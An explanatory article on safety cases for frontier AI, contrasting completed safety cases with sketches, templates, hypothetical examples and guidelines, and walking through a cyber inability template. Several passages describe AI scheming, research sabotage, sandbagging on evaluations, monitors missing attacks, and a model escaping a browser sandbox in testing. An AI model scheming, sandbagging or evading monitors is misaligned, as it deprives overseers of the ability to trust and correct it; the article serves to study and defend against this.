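# Mistaking safety case sketches and templates for completed safety cases in frontier AI

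## What a safety case is and when it counts as complete

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies and armed forces write them for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft, usually before someone senior decides whether the system may go into operation. Since 2024, AI developers, academics and government institutes have applied the idea to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capabilities. Much of what they have published is deliberately unfinished, ranging from partial outlines to complete-looking arguments about invented companies, because they wanted to work out what a safety case for a powerful model might look like. A hurried reader could still take one of these documents as showing that some real model is safe. Recognising that mistake requires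 knowing what a finished safety case contains.

### The Defence Standard definition

Writers on AI mostly borrow their definition of a safety case from British military procurement. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), known to engineers as Defence Standard 00-056, a safety case is a structured argument that uses a "body of evidence" to show that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The argument has to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The same definition appears in the 2007 edition, which AI researchers still cite. The 2023 edition adds that the case continues throughout the system's life and covers people and procedures as well as hardware.

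Under the fuller definition in the 2007 edition, a system is "safe" when somebody has shown that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable and that the remaining risk is at least tolerable, so a safe system can still carry some risk. A risk meets the first condition when the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A claim of safety therefore always includes a judgement about how much risk people should bear.

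The phrases "given application" and "given environment" tie the argument to one system doing one job. The application is what people will use the system for, and the environment is every outside condition it will meet during that use. The contractor has to agree with the Ministry where the system begins and ends, and where it will operate. Hazards come from use as much as from design, so evidence from a helicopter's training flights over farmland does little to show whether it can land on a ship at night. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer whose work the Military Aviation Authority draws on throughout its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, says a safety argument is impossible without a context of use.

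For a general-purpose AI model, the "given application" can be very wide. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, accept that it will often be open-ended use by large numbers of people. The safety case must still specify who can access the model and how. Suppose a case covers a model that customers access through the developer's own servers, where staff monitor for abuse. That case would no longer cover the model if the developer released its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, because the monitoring is part of the system and would be gone. Buhl and colleagues also distinguish a safety case from a developer's safety framework, which is a policy for all of its frontier models. A company that follows its framework exactly must still explain why doing so makes this particular model safe enough.

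### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Suppose a couple want to know whether the gate at the top of their stairs will stop their one-year-old daughter from falling. Their main claim is that this gate, on this staircase, keeps this child off the stairs. They support it with three smaller claims, that she cannot climb the gate, push it out of the wall or work the latch. Their evidence comes from measuring the gate, pulling hard on its frame and watching her fiddle with the latch for a week. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. Here, it is that climbing, pushing and unlatching are the only ways past the gate, and the couple have ruled out each of them.

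Then a neighbour points out that the girl's six-year-old brother leaves the gate open. This is a defeater, a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence too weak. It breaks the argument because nobody had listed this way past the gate. A second defeater could challenge the evidence. The screws are in plasterboard, and one hard pull is a poor test of whether they will hold through six months of small ones. The couple can fit a self-closing hinge and longer screws, or knowingly accept a problem. But if they take the gate to the grandparents' house, or wait until the girl is two and a good climber, most of their evidence no longer applies.

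Kelly writes, and the Military Aviation Authority repeats, that argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without argument is unexplained. The Authority compares the writer of a safety case to a defence lawyer, who has to produce evidence and explain to the jury why it clears the client. The comparison fails in one respect, because a court presumes innocence, whereas the reader of a safety case should assume the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise.

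The Defence Standard's closest term to "defeater" is "counter-evidence", meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim. This is slightly narrower, because a defeater can also be an untested reason for doubt. The UK Ministry of Defence expects contractors to do engineering work that could uncover counter-evidence, not just report any they come across.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The best-known format is Goal Structuring Notation, and the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club publishes its rules in the *GSN Community Standard* (2021). At a glance, a tree looks much the same whether the boxes at the bottom refer to test results or to tests that nobody has run.

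### Conditions for a completed safety case

The Ministry of Defence defines a safety case but does not specify when one is complete. The eight conditions below are synthesized from safety engineering practice, most of it British and military. No regulator has published them as a checklist in this form.

1. The case names one version of one system, and one use. Defence contractors must record the exact configuration of each item they deliver, since two vehicles of the same type can differ in ways that matter. For an AI model the equivalent is the particular model version together with its safeguards and access rules.

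2. Its authors have filled in every claim. Reusable argument patterns are a normal starting point, but as *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, a method for robots and self-driving vehicles, has it, they must be "instantiated and specialised" before they amount to a safety case. The Military Aviation Authority offers no template for aircraft at all, and is wary of one that people could fill in "with minimal critical analysis".

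3. The evidence comes from that system. Early in a project, assumptions stand in for trials that have not happened yet. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for its project teams, allows for this but wants people with direct knowledge of the subject to agree any assumption that evidence cannot replace. Data from earlier use of a system can count too, if the contractor shows that they apply to the updated one.

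4. The case states how much risk is acceptable. In the 2007 standard the contractor agrees these "tolerability criteria" with the duty holder. Buhl and colleagues give an invented example for AI, in which risk becomes unacceptable at a yearly probability of one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

5. Somebody has closed each open item or knowingly accepted it. Defence projects do sometimes pass a milestone with gaps, which they call caveats. The official in charge then has to work out how users will learn of the caveats, who will enforce them, and whether several small ones could combine into something worse.

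6. People independent of the authors have reviewed it. In defence this is the job of an independent safety auditor from a separate organisation, who checks among other things whether the work is "correct, valid and fit for purpose".

7. A duty holder has accepted it. This is the person legally accountable for operating the system safely. For British Army equipment and other land systems, the duty holder signs the safety case jointly with the project's own safety official, and both sign again at every new issue.

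8. Somebody keeps it up to date for as long as the system is in use.

The list is clearly stricter than its sources only on independent review. The Ministry decides case by case whether to appoint an independent auditor, and Buhl and colleagues allow a reviewer from inside the company. The list requires more because the same people should not both prepare a safety argument and declare it acceptable, which is a reason the Military Aviation Authority gives for its own separation from the rest of the Ministry.

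Some of these conditions matter more than others. A document that names no real system, or has no evidence from one, cannot show that any model is safe, however careful its reasoning. A missing signature is a smaller fault, because the evidence may still be good and an outsider can weigh it. A signature alone is also not worth much. For example, officials accepted the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft with work still outstanding.

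A safety case can also be complete if its conclusion is unfavourable, as long as it sets out the shortfalls. The UK Ministry of Defence treats "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion for a safety case and leaves the duty holder to decide whether to use the system anyway.

### Why a completed case still changes

Engineers distinguish the safety case from the safety case report. The case is the full set of material, including the argument, test results, design records and hazard log. The report summarizes that material as of a certain date. Under the Ministry's procedure, officials can approve only the report, not the body of evidence. Calling a safety case "complete" therefore means that, on a particular date, the argument had no gaps, the evidence was in, and an accountable person accepted the remaining risk.

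Kelly describes three stages of a safety case. A preliminary case explains how the project will meet its safety requirements, an interim case follows the first design, and an operational case contains the full argument and evidence just before the system enters use. The UK Ministry of Defence says early reports may lack a complete argument, as long as they show progress towards one. Unfinished safety cases are therefore ordinary in engineering, but they belong to projects that are building a real system and have a schedule that requires somebody to supply the missing parts before people depend on the system.

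Work on the safety case continues afterwards. The Ministry's list of events that should prompt a revision includes structural repairs, a new role or operating environment, information from an accident, and use beyond the system's design life. Staff are also supposed to challenge the case throughout the system's life "in an attempt to refute" it. If new evidence undermines an argument they had accepted, they should question the validity of the whole case and may have to take the system out of service.

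AI models change faster than ships do. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer includes a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and must prepare a new safety case once gains have used up that margin. Upkeep may well be the hardest of the eight conditions for a developer to meet.

Some safety engineers think AI researchers have adopted only the last stage of the safety case process. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for frontier AI focus on the moment of release, so that a model is in effect judged safe because tests at that point found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, and that testing is only one step among many. The criticism is fair to much of the early work, but not all of it. Buhl and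 colleagues briefly mention safety cases that begin before development and continue through a system's life.

### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

Britain first required safety cases in the nuclear industry, under a licensing law of 1965. Most safety law then consisted of detailed rules for particular industries, which governments wrote after accidents and struggled to keep current. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set general goals instead. The Act did not require safety cases, but they became a common way for dangerous industries to show they met its goals. In July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and regulations followed in 1992. He described the safety case as "part of a continuing dialogue between the operator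 and a regulatory body" and did not want it to be a one-off exercise.

The method has since spread to defence, carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and practice differs between fields. In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance firm and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part, while a British military aircraft has a single safety case that its operator owns. Hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is scarce, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, although most practitioners believe they work.

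Frontier AI researchers took up the idea in 2024, when Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework for AI safety cases and pointed to the method's use in six British industries. Buhl and colleagues then described how developers and regulators might use safety cases. By then, two developers had written something similar into their safety policies. Anthropic's plans for more dangerous models included "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind listed a "safety case with red team validation", where a red team is a group that tries to break a system's defences.

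The UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, started a research programme on safety cases and quoted the Defence Standard's definition. It acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024, because the arguments would depend on experiments that no one had done and methods that did not exist. It therefore started with the parts it could write, guessing at details where it had to, and hoped these sketches would later serve as building blocks for full cases.

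## Sketches, templates, hypothetical examples and guidelines

Since 2024 this work has produced four kinds of document, none of them a completed safety case. A safety case sketch is a detailed but partial outline of an argument that relies partly on guesses or on evidence that does not exist yet. A template is a reusable argument with blanks to fill in for a particular system. A hypothetical example sets out a full argument about an invented developer or model. Guidelines describe what a safety case should contain, or how a company should prepare one, and make no argument about any system.

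The couple with the stair gate could learn something from a template, a sketch, a hypothetical example and guidelines, and still not know whether their own gate is safe. A shop might give every customer a template reading "[child] cannot climb this gate because it is [height] tall". An engineer's sketch might explain in detail why toddlers fail to work a certain latch, but assume the wall is brick and leave the screws to be checked later. A hypothetical example would describe an imaginary family who measured their gate, pulled on it and found that it held. Guidelines would tell parents to test the latch and find out what the wall is made of.

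The table compares the four kinds with the eight conditions for a completed safety case.

| Condition | Sketch | Template | Hypothetical example | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Names one version of one system, and one use | No real system, though often a precise imagined use | No, these are blanks | Invented ones only | No |
| 2. Every claim filled in | Some | No | Usually | No claims to fill in |
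| 3. Evidence from that system | No | No | Invented results only | Can only ask for it |
| 4. States how much risk is acceptable | Sometimes, as an illustration | Usually a blank | Sometimes, with an invented figure | Can propose a limit |
| 5. Open items closed or knowingly accepted | Can list them | Can list common ones | In the story only | Can only ask for it |
| 6. Independent review | Of the reasoning only | Of the reasoning only | Of the reasoning only | Can only ask for it |
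| 7. Acceptance by a duty holder | No | No | In the story only | Can say who should decide |
| 8. Upkeep while the system is in use | No | No | Can describe a procedure | Can only ask for it |

The hypothetical example comes closest to a completed safety case, but only because its authors can invent whatever a real case would need. Outside experts can independently review the reasoning in a sketch, and AISI planned to have people look for its weaknesses. A favourable review would mean only that the argument could work if someone found the evidence.

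### Why sketches guess and templates leave blanks

In 2024, AISI wanted researchers to guess at details because it thought detailed sketches of part of a safety case were easier "to inspect for holes" than broad arguments, even if many of the details turned out wrong. The bare claim that "monitoring will catch misbehaviour" gives a critic very little to attack. AISI's example concerns AI control, which means measures that keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to. A developer might support a control argument by hiring a red team to try to break the measures. To sketch that argument in detail, researchers have to choose where the model runs, which measures contain it and what the red team may try. A critic can then object to a specific choice, for example that the red team had too little freedom.

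Each guess also makes the sketch less useful to anyone whose system differs from the imagined one. Templates, which engineers had already applied to autonomous systems, apply to more systems because they leave those details open. AISI expected a combination of the two to be ideal, but said it did not know how much formal structure would suit AI safety cases. It thought most of the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments.

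Templates vary in scope. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) covers a single argument, that a model is unable to give serious help with cyberattacks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and gives reusable patterns for problems that AI developers often meet. One pattern deals with marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what was there before, in cases where nobody knows the true level of either. Another deals with a model that the developer keeps updating after release. Starting from such a pattern could save a developer a good deal of work, but the developer would still have to do all of the testing.

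AISI's statement that full safety cases were "not yet possible" applied only to future, more advanced models. AISI thought that 2024 models were not capable enough to pose certain severe risks, such as humans permanently losing control of an AI system, and that capability tests were enough to argue this. So the statement did not rule out a completed safety case for a 2024 model. AISI also warned readers not to expect high confidence from that year's sketches, and labelled the details of its diagram "for intuition only".

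### What the sketches leave out

The detail that helps a critic can mislead a casual reader, because a description of an imagined model looks much like a description of a real one. The sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* by Buhl and colleagues concerns an imagined model with one trillion parameters, which took 10²⁶ calculations to train and is open to anyone with a free online account. It makes an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a particular harm. Under "evidence", the sketch lists documents that a developer would still have to produce, including an evaluation report, the results of consulting experts and a report from outside testers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* says that the sketch is "only meant to illustrate what a safety case might look like", and does not claim that a case built this way would be sufficient or sound,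 even for the next few models.

In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a 2024 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Roger Grosse outlined three ways a developer might show that an ASL-4 model will not sabotage the people relying on it. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models more dangerous than any it had at the time. One sketch relies on studying the model's inner workings, another on control measures, and the third on the incentives that training creates. Grosse wrote that none of them fully addresses the risk of sabotage, and that the post was not an official Anthropic plan.

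The most exact account of missing pieces comes from *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a later sketch with the same first author as *Safety cases for frontier AI*. The sketch describes an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. To prevent this, the company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judges the debate, and the training rewards them based on that judgment. The hope is to design the rules so that honesty is the winning strategy.

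The argument needs four claims to be true:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. At that point, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays below a limit, ε, while the company uses the system, because training continues.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with an error rate of ε.

For the fourth claim, the sketch treats every error as if it were the worst possible. If sabotaging a piece of research takes Z bad actions, a developer can calculate how likely the system is to take that many in one session, given ε and the total number of actions. The calculation is easy, but the sketch leaves the quantities as variables, so a developer would have to find the values for its own system and defend them.

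The first claim has a more basic problem. It requires evidence that the debaters did not hold back good strategies during training, and the authors say they do not currently know how to get it. They list several research ideas instead. The debate method they had in mind was also still unpublished. The second claim depends on small errors in the system's probability estimates not changing the final answer. The authors are unsure how to support this and "leave the evidence box blank".

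Other gaps were deliberate. The paper lists three ways the agent could do harm but, for simplicity, addresses only one, false research papers. It assumes a setting in which a few bad actions cannot do much damage, and says this probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. Its diagram shows in grey the surrounding parts a complete safety case would include. The paper concludes that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

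The blank box was still useful to them. They report that writing the sketch clarified their thinking and gave them ideas that became the basis for the alignment part of AISI's research agenda. Finding a gap helps with planning research, but a company deciding whether to use a particular agent would learn from the same gap only that it was not ready to rely on the argument.

### Invented developers and invented results

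A sketch with a blank box at least looks unfinished. A hypothetical example can look complete, and sometimes it includes test results.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, provide the clearest instance. They define scheming as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Most of the paper sketches arguments that a developer could make against this risk, and lists the assumptions behind each. The authors organise these arguments around a formula:

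P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome follows, if it does)

A developer can try to show that any one of the three factors is small. For example, if a model had a one in ten chance of being able to scheme, the overall risk could not exceed one in ten, whatever the other two factors were. The authors use the formula to organise their reasoning and do not estimate its terms. They say that probabilities produced by current methods would very likely be miscalibrated, meaning that they would not match how often things really happen, and that many of the assumptions their arguments need had not been confidently satisfied.

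The next section, "Example safety case", does contain numbers. An imaginary developer wants an AI agent to prepare training data for other models. It first tries to argue that the agent cannot scheme, but drops this argument because the agent does too well on tests of the relevant reasoning. It next tries to argue that the agent could not do any harm, but the agent succeeds in about half of its simulated attacks. The developer then adds monitoring and tests it over several rounds. In the last round, the automated monitor misses 1% of attacks, and human reviewers miss 0.5% of those it flags, so about 1.5% of attacks get through. Half of these fail through the agent's own mistakes, leaving a success rate of roughly 0.75%, which a judge declares acceptable.

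No one ran any of these tests. The paper presents the results in the present tense, with phrases such as "we find", as if reporting an experiment. The section does open with a warning that the example is "not meant to be the most realistic" and that using it in practice would take more research. According to a footnote, one of the monitoring methods had not yet gone through the validation the example describes. But the main warning comes several pages before the 0.75% figure, so anyone who copied only the paragraph with that figure would omit the warning. The imagined agent can also do tasks that take a research engineer six to eight hours, and the paper predicted that developers would have such agents by early 2026. Now that the date has passed, the agent sounds less hypothetical than it did in 2024.

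The example also has a strength, since it shows two of the developer's arguments failing. An author who wanted only to reassure readers would probably have left them out.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, also write about a hypothetical developer. Its AI assistant could help a malicious beginner cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards, so an inability argument is not available. The developer has to show that the safeguards reduce the danger enough. The method runs roughly as follows:

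1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the danger.
2. A red team tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how much time this takes.
3. The developer feeds those times into what the authors call an uplift model. This estimates the harm to expect without the assistant, then the harm to expect with it, and takes the difference.
4. If the result is above a threshold, T, the developer does not release the assistant. After release the red team keeps working, and the developer responds before the estimate rises past T.

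According to the paper, developers could carry out this evaluation now, which puts it much closer to use than the debate sketch. The paper is open about its made-up inputs. For example, the developer gives itself one month to correct a growing problem, a figure the paper calls an "arbitrary stand-in" for however long a real company would need. The outline of the safety case does not fix the threshold T, the class of risk X or the route to harm Y. A real developer would have to choose all three, and its conclusion would depend heavily on those choices. The same red-team results could support a claim of safety at one value of T and rule it out at a stricter one.

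### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out what the company intends to do. In it, OpenAI says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI says this documentation would "ideally" rise to the level of a safety case.

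The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity in behaviour. It describes its list as "initial guidelines" and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practices.

Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) summarised the guidelines' three parts in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn. The technical part covers training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI wants its staff to review training data by hand and automatically, and to fix training tasks that a model can score well on by cheating. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Models should run in environments with several layers of security and records that nobody can alter afterwards.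 If staff do not respond to a high-priority alert in time, the training run should pause automatically.

The operational part covers who reviews the documentation and who can stop a run. The last part covers investigations of serious incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. Researchers should run experiments to find the cause, and the company should publish the findings once the investigation ends. Bu's article presents all this as firm requirements, but it also reports that OpenAI was still introducing the measures internally and expected to revise them over the following weeks.

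If OpenAI does all of this, its models may well be safer. But the guidelines contain no argument that a particular training run is safe, and a company could follow all of them and still have a dangerous run. They also raise a difficulty that mostly doesn't come up in the other documents. A safety case for a release can use tests of the finished model, but a case for continuing to train has to predict what the model will become. Evidence from the current model helps, but it may no longer apply once training has changed the model.

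### Borderline documents

Authors do not use these labels consistently. Clymer and colleagues use "Example Safety Case" in their title, but write that the paper "sketches a safety case" and call it "this safety case sketch" in the caption of a table of terms. By the definitions used here, the paper is a hypothetical example because it describes an "end-to-end argument" about an invented developer, and partly a template because it leaves the values of T, X and Y open. Balesni and colleagues use "Example safety case" in the body of their paper and "Example safety case sketch" in the appendix. In the debate paper, Buhl and colleagues list the cyber template among published "sketches".

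People often seem to use "sketch" for any safety case that is not a real one. This does little harm, because whichever of the three labels a reader prefers for Clymer's paper, the developer and the assistant in it are both hypothetical.

"Instantiation" is a more troublesome word. Safety engineers use it for filling in a template with the details of a particular system, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes cyber inability templates as "domain-specific instantiations". These templates specify the subject, cyberattacks, but leave the model blank. A reader who knows the engineering meaning could easily think the argument had already been applied to a real system.

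A template partly filled with real results would be harder to classify. Suppose a developer applies a five-claim template to its newest model and supports three of the claims with tests on that model, while the other two still rest on assumptions. The document is no longer just a template, because it names a real system and contains some evidence from it. If the developer has a plan for supporting the other two claims, the document is an unfinished safety case, much like the interim cases that engineers write during a project. No developer appears to have published such a document.

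The value of the three results depends on how the five claims fit together, which a count of filled boxes doesn't show. If the model is safe only when all five are true, the main conclusion doesn't yet have adequate support, because either of the remaining two could be false. The gap matters less if an unsupported claim was only a backup. In their example, Balesni and colleagues use evidence about an agent's goals this way, as a separate argument that strengthens one based on monitoring. The debate paper likewise suggests that several independent arguments might add up to a decent safety case even if each has flaws.

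A document can also sound hypothetical when it is not. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 and reaches a conclusion about their risk. Anthropic staff and METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed it. Whatever its faults, it belongs with developers' reports on their actual models, even though its title calls it a pilot and it describes the work as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its safety policy. According to a summary of Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), working with real deployments exposed critical constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

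## A template step by step: arguing that a model cannot aid serious cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* lays out an inability argument about cyberattacks. Arthur Goemans and six colleagues wrote it in 2024 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They chose this kind of argument because they considered it the simplest and best understood. Developers already relied on it, often without spelling it out, when they treated a model's poor results on tests for dangerous capabilities as a reason to release it. The template sets out the reasoning that connects such results to the decision to release. Goemans and colleagues write that it "does not guarantee safety", since some of its claims could be false, and they define its "AI System" as hypothetical.

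### From the objective to the evidence

The argument runs downwards from a broad claim about safety to a test score.

| Step | Claim the developer would make | What the template provides |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Releasing the system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind | Out of scope |
| Risk areas | Cyber, weapons, loss of control and other risks are each acceptable, and so is their total | Out of scope, apart from the cyber claim |
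| Kinds of attack | The system does not help with known kinds of cyberattack and poses no risk of new kinds | An argument, with open doubts |
| Risk models | The system cannot help a given attacker use a given method on a given target | One worked example |
| Proxy tasks | The system does badly on tests that stand in for the real attack | Two types of test, with no fixed set of tasks |
| Evaluation | The system scored no higher than a junior professional, and testers got the best out of it | A blank for the result |

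The top two steps are out of scope. Goemans and colleagues leave someone else to decide how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. They express the limit in words because nobody could reliably convert test scores into a probability of harm, and a number would look more rigorous than it was. The split into risk areas needs evidence that the list includes every major danger and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to rely on outside assessors for this.

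The template separates known kinds of cyberattack from new ones. A developer cannot test a model on an attack that nobody has thought of, so it would instead watch for new attacks after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if necessary. This part of the argument depends on the developer noticing a problem and acting on it, so it is not really an inability argument. The template lists two defeaters for it: harm could spread faster than the developer responds, and the developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

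For known attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" looks for and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as a power or water network. This attacker might be a data analyst with a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks. The template has seven tiers of attacker, from novices to well-resourced states. An AI model gives "uplift" if it enables an attacker to perform like someone in a higher tier. For the data analyst, the next tier is a "cybersecurity apprentice", typically someone with one to three years of professional experience.

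The developer only needs to test the easiest risk models, since the argument assumes that a model too weak to help an amateur with a basic attack is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This saves a lot of work, but tiers of skill can miss added risk. For example, an expert who uses a model to attack ten times as many targets stays in the same tier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that later work should cover the scale and frequency of attacks. For a report on its Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind instead worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step in several high-impact attacks and how far AI could reduce it.

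Testers cannot let volunteers attack a real power network, so they use proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. To interpret a score, the developer needs to know how well real non-experts and apprentices perform with only internet search. Even a careful experiment may misjudge this, because volunteers do not have a criminal's motives or constraints. Testers under commercial pressure might also choose tasks that the model is bad at.

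The template's lowest-level claim is about one result, that the model did not score higher than the apprentice baseline. This wording is slightly flawed because a model that exactly matched the apprentice would pass, although helping a non-expert match an apprentice is what the paper means by uplift. Anyone filling in the template would have to fix this.

A low score can also mislead. The testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The template tries to rule out the first by having testers improve their prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task) until more effort stops improving the results. Fine-tuning is also the main evidence against sandbagging, because a model should struggle to hide an ability while it trains on correct solutions. Some doubt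 remains in both cases, since the examples may be poor and a hostile state may have better private data than the testers.

### What a developer would have to add

To turn the template into a completed case about cyber risk from one named model, a developer would have to supply at least the following:

1. The exact version of the model, and how people will get access to it. If the company releases the weights, it cannot withdraw the copies, so its analysis has to look further ahead.
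2. A limit on acceptable cyber risk, with reasons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among the AI companies in this industry group on core cyber thresholds, which could be a starting point.
3. A full set of risk models in place of the single worked example. Outside experts should check it, and a national cybersecurity agency could help with attack methods that governments keep secret.
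4. Actual test tasks, with evidence of how people at the relevant skill levels perform on them.
5. The model's results in each kind of test. These could include automated tests, automated tests with a human helping, and experiments in which people use the model. Independent reviewers should see the transcripts as well as the scores.
6. A working system for spotting new attacks, a procedure for revising the case, and a tested way to take the model offline.
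7. An answer to each of the template's eight defeaters, and to any others that reviewers raise.
8. Arguments about the company itself. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says a full case for a current system would also need these, and gives safety culture and the knowledge and training of staff as examples.

Several of the technical claims depend on the organisational arguments. Good test design does not help much if staff are afraid to report a bad result or executives will not approve a shutdown. The developer would still need an independent review and a person accountable for accepting the remaining risk. All this would cover only cyber risk. To claim that the model was safe overall, the developer would have to make similar cases for biological weapons, loss of control and every other major danger.

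### Reviewing seven pieces of the argument

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how sure a reader could be of an argument built on this template. They expanded the part about new kinds of attack with invented details. In their fragment, a developer claims it can detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off.

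The claim has seven components. Three are about how well the evidence supports each stage, and three are about whether that evidence can be trusted, for example whether a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. The last is that the stages follow each other without delay. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave each component a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. If the components are independent, the probability that all seven are true is their product:

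0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, so the result is negative and counts as zero. Seven claims that each look fairly likely can therefore give very little support to the conclusion.

They then calculated that a reader would need about 99.3% confidence in every component to be 95% confident in the fragment, because 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. A full safety case would be much larger. If it consisted of ten independent fragments, each at 95%, confidence in the whole case would be only about 60%.

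These figures do not estimate how good the template is. The method treats every claim as necessary and independent, so it can penalise a thorough author for breaking an argument into more steps. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method is better for comparing versions of an argument than for producing a final figure. They also cite interviews with 19 safety case practitioners, only one of whom had a positive view of putting numbers on confidence.

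Their work on defeaters is probably more useful to a reviewer. They raise two against the fragment: past attacks have gone undetected for many weeks, and managers under pressure may ignore the shutdown procedure. In their example, refuting the first would increase confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, and refuting the second only to 0.20. They also estimate that the first would take less effort to investigate, so a reviewer should start there. Under the method they follow, the main claim has no support until someone has refuted each defeater or explicitly accepted the remaining doubt.

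Accepting the doubt about detection is hard because someone would have to judge how likely the company is to miss a new kind of attack, and how much damage the attack would do, before anyone knows what it looks like. Barrett and colleagues do not solve this problem, but they suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that society can withstand attacks nobody foresaw.

They also estimated how likely the template's own eight defeaters were to hold. Without access to human experts, they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, while the estimate for the defeater about models evading fine-tuning was 19%. The results barely changed between runs, but that is weak evidence of accuracy, because 50 copies of one model share the same biases. The researchers expected further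 work on the safety case to address most of these defeaters.

For a real case, they recommend challenges first from the team that wrote it, then from colleagues outside that team, and finally from outsiders. They mention an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. One of the people involved said the reviewers found it partly because they were not biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

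### Whether the argument still works for leading models

The AI Security Institute expected the template to work for systems with low enough capabilities, and warned that confidence in it should fall as test results approached dangerous levels. Models have since become much more capable. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. By June 2026, the institute had reported that a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step corporate network intrusion exercise without human help, according to Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*.

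OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In one test, it broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

A developer could not honestly fill in the template for Astra and reach the intended conclusion. The template's central claim is that the model would not raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice even without safeguards, but Astra can do work far beyond an apprentice's ability by itself. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra relies on safeguards, including training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and restricting its most advanced cyber capabilities.

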